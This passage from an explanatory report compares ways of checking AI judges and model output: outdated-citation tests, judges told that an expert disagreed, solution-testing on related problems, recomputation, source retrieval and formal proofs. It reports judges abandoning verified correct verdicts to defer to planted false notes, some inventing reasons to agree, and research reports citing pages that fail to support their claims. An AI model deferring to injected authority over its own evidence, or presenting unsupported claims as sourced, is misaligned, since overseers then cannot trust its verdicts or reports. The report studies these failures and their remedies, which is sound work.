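The protocol uses about four times as many tokens (units of text) as a single call and costs five to six times as much, roughly $20 per 1,000 comparisons at GPT-5.5's prices. It wouldn't help with the specific false claim about the GPS clocks, because even without a citation, the record would contain an exact figure and a named mechanism, which look like good support.

### Two documents and an incomplete record

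In Shah and colleagues' test of outdated citations, the judge has to work out whether one document has replaced another from their titles, dates and abstracts, none of which state the replacement. The test uses 48 replaced internet standards, for which the publisher's index gives the right answer. Besides the controls with earlier dates, it includes 48 decoys, in which a newer document amends the older one but leaves it in force.

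When the judges also had a correct record of replacements, they caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the record would do as well. The researchers then deleted half the entries, so the record listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the faulty record | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
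|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

This is strong evidence that judges can check but don't. They had the same documents each time, but a record that appeared to settle the matter made them miss replacements they could otherwise find.

The warning worked much better here than the one-sentence instructions did with images. With it, Gemini caught 21 more of the 24 outdated citations, while its false alarms on the 48 decoys rose from none to 6, so it became better at telling the two apart. The warning gave the judge a reason to distrust one particular source, and the judge had better evidence available. Shah and colleagues point out that false alarms returned to the level seen with documents alone, so the judges had probably gone back to relying on the documents rather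 than learned to weigh them against the record.

Gemini may also have detected more than it reported. When the researchers added an option to flag conflicts between the record and the evidence, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations. The other judges rarely or never used it.

Even when the judges read the documents, they may have relied partly on similar titles as a shortcut. Without a record, the only decoys they flagged were those whose two documents had nearly identical titles. They also caught fewer real replacements when the titles differed. Claude caught 30 of 33 with similar titles and 7 of 15 with different ones, while Gemma caught 29 of 33 and 2 of 15.

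The full test requires 1,152 verdicts per judge and a reliable index to supply the answers. The results for legal documents are much weaker. Shah and colleagues also tried the method on Indian rules for rooftop solar power, but their answer key failed its quality checks. A judge with a perfect score on the test could still accept a precise misquotation from a document that is in force.

### Judges that can inspect the work

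Some judge models can run code, query a database or open files to check whether another model completed a task. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four such judges on five sets of tasks. They recorded each judge's verdict, then repeated the evaluation with a note that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The judges changed up to 40% of their correct verdicts to match the note's false conclusion.

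In one task, a model had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the work because, according to a note, an expert had failed it. A panel of three models, one of them also a tested judge, compared the judges' behaviour with and without the note. It classified 67–75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals as cases where the judge investigated about as thoroughly as it had without the note and reached the right conclusion, but then deferred to the note. The two open-weight judges more often stopped looking early or invented a reason to agree.

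A judge can fail because it can't check, because it doesn't check, or because it checks and then ignores what it found. Telling the third kind of judge to look harder may not help. The Claude judges that took more steps were slightly more likely to reverse a correct verdict, although they may have taken more steps because their tasks were harder.

The best of the four remedies Brown and colleagues tried with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a one-line instruction not to defer to any stated verdict. It cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful ones, where the judge had been wrong and the note was right, from 30% to 12%. If we treat helpful reversals as hits and harmful ones as false alarms, sensitivity rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. The instruction mostly made the judge less likely to change its verdict, which is still useful if its first verdicts are usually right.

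Requiring the judge to cite specific evidence for each requirement did worse. Harmful reversals fell only to 16% and helpful ones fell to 19%, so the judge responded almost equally to true and false notes.

Adding the one-line instruction takes almost no effort, but inspecting the work takes many steps. Brown and colleagues ran every evaluation six times, three with the note and three without. Tools also can't settle a claim if the environment contains no evidence about it. For example, a report might state that a program crashed because two processes wrote to one file at the same moment, and that a code change fixed this. The tests may all pass even if the crash had a different cause.

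### Testing a solution on related problems

A judge that can't follow a difficult proof may still be able to test whether the proof is useful. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a model a proposed solution to a research-level mathematics problem and ask it to solve related problems whose answers are known. The solution's score is the share of attempts that succeed. A correct solution should contain a method that also works on the related problems, so it should help more than a polished but wrong one.

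The test used 70 problems written by mathematics faculty, each with nine model-written solutions, four correct and five incorrect. With OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the top-scoring solution was correct for 76.3% of problems, compared with 67.2% when the same model judged the solutions directly. The chance that a correct solution outscored an incorrect one rose from 71.4% to 79.6%. Because that measure doesn't depend on a threshold for acceptance, the increase means the model was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, not just stricter.

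Son and colleagues then examined 112 wrong solutions that the direct judge had scored above average and the new method had scored below average. Of these, 71% skipped necessary steps and 31% relied on an outside result without deriving it or giving its conditions. These solutions may have won credit by sounding authoritative, but Son and colleagues don't report how often correct solutions relied on outside results.

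The method is expensive to set up. The researchers paid authors about $600 for each package of a problem, its related problems and their solutions. They used 64 runs per solution, although as few as eight gave similar scores. The direct judge also had 64 runs, so the improvement didn't come from more computation. On easier, competition-level problems, direct judging with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B put a correct solution first 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the new method. A model that can already solve the related problems doesn't need the solution, so its success is weak evidence that the solution is right.

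A false claim can also help a model solve a related problem. The specific false claim about GPS clocks accounts for the satellites' speed but not their height. The same reasoning correctly implies that a clock on the International Space Station runs slower than one on the ground, because the station orbits so low that speed affects the clock more than height does. A model tested on that problem would get the direction right and credit the false claim.

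### Recomputing the numbers

The easiest check is arithmetic. In Pradhan and Goley's investment scenario, a few lines of code could calculate an interval of 73.3–76.7% from the 75% retention rate and the 2,400 accounts. The analyst's impossible interval of 74.97–75.03% would clearly fail this check. Unlike the three instructions they tried, the calculation doesn't depend on whether a model treats the analyst's figures as suspect.

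But the program needs a tolerance, which works like a criterion. The interval in the sound message, 72–78%, is about 1.7 times as wide as the calculated one, perhaps because the analyst corrected for comparing several groups. A program that required an exact match would reject the sound message as well.

The marketing scenario is harder because the message doesn't name the statistical test. A program that assumed an ordinary test would flag both the faulty p-value and the supposedly sound one. The health message doesn't include the data needed to recompute its correlation. Recomputing from the messages alone therefore exposes only one of the three planted faults.

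The check also can't detect an invented figure that is consistent with the other numbers. An analyst who had never looked at an account could pass by reporting 75% retention, 2,400 accounts and an interval of 73.3–76.7%.

### Opening the cited sources

Invented figures are easier to catch if they come with a source that someone can open. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web citations, then retrieved the cited pages. Software tested whether each link worked, and a model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim.

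For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims. A judge that only confirmed that a source existed and was relevant would miss most of the unsupported claims.

More searching made the problem worse. As the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of its claims that passed fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 80% to 58%. The links and topics stayed good throughout.

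A failed claim isn't necessarily false, because Onweller and colleagues counted a claim as failed if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain. Their software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, though the writer may not have meant the source to support all of them. The model judge could also make mistakes, although the researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts.

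This check requires retrieving every cited page and making two model calls for each claim-source pair. It can't catch a precise false claim that the source also makes, or one copied accurately from a document that has since been replaced.

### Formal proof checking

A formal proof checker is the strictest of these tools. Barring bugs in the checker or unproved assumptions that someone has added, it accepts a step only if the step follows from definitions and earlier results by fixed rules, so naming a theorem is not enough. To use Hall's theorem, for example, a proof must first show that the graph in question meets the theorem's condition. In the flawed solution to the cupcake problem, the graph may have no lines. Any one person would then have no acceptable items, and the condition would fail because it would require 0 ≥ 1. The checker would therefore reject the proof at this step, however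 convincing its wording.

The main drawback is that a person or a model has to rewrite every definition and step in the checker's language. A failed check is also ambiguous, since the original proof may be wrong or the translation may be incomplete.

The checker also cannot verify that the formal statement matches the original problem. Suppose the translator mistakenly wrote that each run of cupcakes contains exactly one cupcake. Drawing lines to single cupcakes would then be correct, and the checker would accept a valid proof of a much easier theorem. Someone still has to compare the two statements. If a model judge does this, it may again accept a mismatch because the two technical texts look alike.
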